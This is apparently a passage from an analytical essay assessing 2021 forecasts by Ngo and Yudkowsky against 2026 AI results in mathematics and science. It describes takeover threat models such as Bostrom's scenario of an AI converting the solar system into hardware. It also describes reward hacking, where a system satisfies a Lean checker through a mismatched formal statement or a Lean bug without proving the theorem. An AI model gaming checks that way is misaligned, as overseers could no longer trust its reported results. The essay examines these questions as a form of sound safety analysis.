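There is much less to report about running experiments. *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, describes a meeting in August where AI researchers and medical scientists discussed what their systems couldn't do. One neuroscientist described projects that follow thousands of genes across hundreds of cell types, more than anyone could keep track of by reading papers. Agents could help decide which hypotheses to test, and might *eventually* control laboratory instruments,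 so that one experiment's results shaped the next.

An Ai2 scientist said that current agents are also hard to redirect during a long investigation. When an experiment gives an unexpected result or a new paper changes what researchers know, they have to revise the agent's instructions or tools without starting again. Barnett and Gillen built their argument on these obstacles. Systems that need a person to redirect them don't yet overcome such obstacles alone, so we can't learn from them whether doing so makes a system dangerous.

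AI has done badly at choosing research questions in at least one case. Ai2's AutoDiscovery system looks for surprising patterns in data and suggests hypotheses. When cancer researchers used it, some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. It became much more useful once the researchers supplied their own knowledge. This is one institute's experience with one system, and stronger models may choose better.

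Even in mathematics, people chose nearly all the questions. A colleague suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, and OpenAI gave its model thousands of problems that mathematicians had already found interesting. A partial exception is an unrequested result that Claude produced during its failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis and offered to write up as a paper. But Claude was working on a famous question that somebody had given it.

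### Why mathematics went first

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to OpenAI's August results by arguing that mathematics has special advantages. According to eWeek's summary, it offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice, while cancer research and military strategy do not. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't prove that a system can reason about science in general.

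Quick checks also make long arguments easier. Shulman's reasoner, which gets 1% of its steps wrong, usually makes a mistake somewhere in a 100-step argument. If each step is checked immediately and the reasoner can redo any that fail, it will need an average of about 101 attempts at individual steps to get all 100 right. If each check is an experiment that takes a month, those attempts will take more than eight years.

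Yudkowsky would explain AI's earlier success in mathematics by saying that the subject is shallower than science. He and Marcus would both expect AI to succeed there first, so we can't tell from the order who is right. We could tell from how AI does on deep problems whose answers are quick to check, and on shallow problems whose answers are slow to check.

Two cases fit Marcus's explanation better. The Riemann hypothesis seems to be a deep problem whose solution can be checked quickly. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. AI still helped solve the hypothesis. AutoDiscovery, however, was poor at judging whether a statistical pattern makes clinical sense. That may be a shallower problem, at least for an experienced doctor, but confirming the judgement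 takes a long time.

Two cases can't settle the matter, and we don't know how deep the Riemann proof is. Experts told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument doesn't make sense to them. OpenAI's earlier result about the zeros, which also surprised specialists, may be less original than it looks. Leech and colleagues note that the paper reporting it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

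Still, it is hard to dismiss all of this as repetition of what people have written. Most mathematicians believed a square grid was nearly the best arrangement for unit distances, and many expected the matrix exponent to be 2. A system that only recombined published opinions would have reached the same conclusions.

If quick checks matter most, AI's progress in a science will depend heavily on how fast that science can test ideas. One speaker at Ai2's meeting hoped to build a "virtual tissue", a computer model that would connect models of single cells with models of whole patients. If it were accurate, AI could practise some biology at computer speed, but where it was wrong, AI would be rewarded for ideas that work only in the model.

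### What the record says about generality

The generality claim has proved fairly accurate. The same family of Claude models found the Jacobian counterexample, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and searched for enzymes, while OpenAI's Astra models did both mathematics and physics. Bensinger expected developers to reach general reasoners before they found narrow systems that could do even one science. That is more or less what happened in research mathematics.

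As Ngo predicted, AI surpassed most people at proving theorems long before it could do every job. But he expected narrow systems, extrapolating from ones like AlphaGo, which could only play Go, and the systems that succeeded can also write legal letters and translate Chinese. His idea that a system which memorises enough patterns gradually builds a model of the world has held up much better. This idea suggests that successful systems would be broad, so it was always hard to reconcile with his forecast of narrow ones.

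Neither the results nor the general factor in benchmark scores shows why general models are good at several sciences. To find out, researchers would have to improve a model's mathematics alone and then see whether its biology improved. Biology's slower progress doesn't settle the question either, because experiments would take time even for a system that understood biology perfectly.

Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The physics results show models succeeding a little outside those fields, but theoretical physics is still close to mathematics.

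Yudkowsky has a problem whether current models have little general intelligence or a lot. If they have little, his forecast about the village idiot was badly wrong, since no village idiot could disprove the unit distance conjecture. If they have a lot, the forecast stands, but such systems have been doing research for months under human direction without causing the catastrophe he expects from them. He could reasonably answer that they don't have enough yet, but he never said how much would be enough.

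### What it says about goals

The mathematical results count against the widest form of the goal claim. A model receives a problem, works for a few hours and returns a proof, without needing suppliers, money or influence. Barnett and Gillen included the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of large scientific projects, which now looks like a mistake. The results count less against Yudkowsky's position, because he had always thought mathematics safer than research into the physical world.

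In a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to help with the task. When Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis, it wrote up what it had found and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude couldn't have converted the solar system, so its behavior tells us little about what a much more powerful system would do. But it does show that an AI can do serious work on the problem without treating every limit on its resources as an obstacle to remove.

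The Riemann proof is less clear-cut than the results that took one prompt. Alpöge had to keep going for months, decide which setting to try next and notice when two ideas might fit together, much like the coach in Ngo's analogy. A defender of the goal claim can say that the project needed a goal-directed mind and that a human supplied it. We could test this if a later model found an equally hard proof from a single prompt, although that model might be doing Alpöge's part within its own reasoning.

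In a 2021 write-up, Ngo distinguished training on bounded tasks, where developers reward a system for finishing something limited, from open-ended training, where they reward it for achieving long-term goals in a rich environment. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from open-ended training. He thought this danger was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals in the real world is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky agreed that bounded tasks might help, but he thought the benefit would come from the bounds rather than from human feedback. He also didn't think building good environments would delay developers for long.

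The mathematical results all came from bounded tasks, so they are evidence about the kind of work both men considered less dangerous. Nobody has reported results from the kind they worried about, which would include training a system to run a laboratory for years and rewarding it for what the laboratory discovered.

Even bounded work needs careful checking. Torres recounts four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed asking about any AI-written Lean proof. Two of them are whether the formal statement matches the intended one and whether the code exploits a bug in Lean. A system that used a mismatched statement or a bug to satisfy the checker without proving the theorem would be reward hacking. The checks on the Riemann proof covered both questions. For one of OpenAI's earlier results, however, three researchers found that the Lean proof didn't correspond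 to the written proof that came with it, so the Lean check hadn't verified the written argument.

### Forecasts that could not fail

Yudkowsky's doubts about science papers were already hard to test when he expressed them. Ngo suggested that a future model might hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky replied that the model could do this with arguments it had read online, and asked whether it would make good points that no professor had made. Published papers wouldn't count either, since three MIT students had already written a program whose nonsense papers fooled journals. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find a test whose result they would predict differently.

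That problem is partly solved in mathematics. A new theorem is a result nobody had established before, and a computer can check its proof regardless of how impressive the paper sounds. By this standard, AI was producing original, correct papers in large numbers by October 2026, five years after the debate. OpenAI had to withdraw 3 of its October proofs and repair 14 others within days, but repairs are normal in new mathematical research.

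Whether this refutes Yudkowsky depends on how we read him. He was talking about science, and he considered mathematics easier. The GPT-5 he imagined was only a larger GPT-3, whereas developers also trained the real GPT-5 to reason. The famous results came from later models. He may have been right to doubt a scaled-up GPT-3, but his doubt was too pessimistic as a guide to how soon AI would write correct research papers.

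The words "shallow" and "deep" caused more trouble, because neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo proposed a way to measure depth before seeing the result. When AI succeeds at something, Yudkowsky can conclude that the task was shallower than he thought, and he said in the debate that such surprises are to be expected. He can also conclude that the system has become deep and is therefore dangerous. Ngo can call any successful method shallow. As a result, no proof by an AI could have counted against either of their views.

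Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof shows how hard the predictions are to judge. He called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. In 2021 he had said it was no coincidence that nanomachinery offered a path to world-changing power and the Riemann hypothesis did not. The two statements are compatible, because a proof can be harmless even if the ability behind it is dangerous. Uranium at 15% is similar, since it is well short of what bomb makers usually want but most of the work of enriching it is done. Still, he gave no hint in 2021 that he would treat a proof as a warning. His warning also relies on the generality claim, that ability in mathematics comes with ability in more dangerous fields.

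Ngo was also vague about research. He didn't say which "many types" of it AI would master before it became general, or what would count as general, but he tried to make a different prediction more exact. Yudkowsky had said that an AI would pass an unrestricted Turing test, in which it must pass as human in conversation, only after the world ended. Ngo proposed specifying three numbers: how competent the judge is, how competent the people the AI imitates are, and how many hours the judge spends preparing. Similar numbers for research might include how long an expert would need, how long a check takes and how often a person intervenes.

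Other forecasts were clear, but nobody has tested them. Ngo predicted that an AI trained only to answer questions, even one that did so as well as a person, would have nearly as much trouble acting in the world as chimpanzees have with science. Companies have trained their models both to answer questions and to act, so the success of today's agents doesn't count against his prediction. Nobody has spent as much on a system trained in only one science as companies spend on general models, so we don't know how capable such a system could become.

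The protein-built nanomachinery does not exist yet either. Yudkowsky's forecast about it would be wrong if an AI designed the machines and people carried on much as before. But he expects such a design to come from a system able to end the world, so if he is right, there may be nobody left to confirm the forecast.
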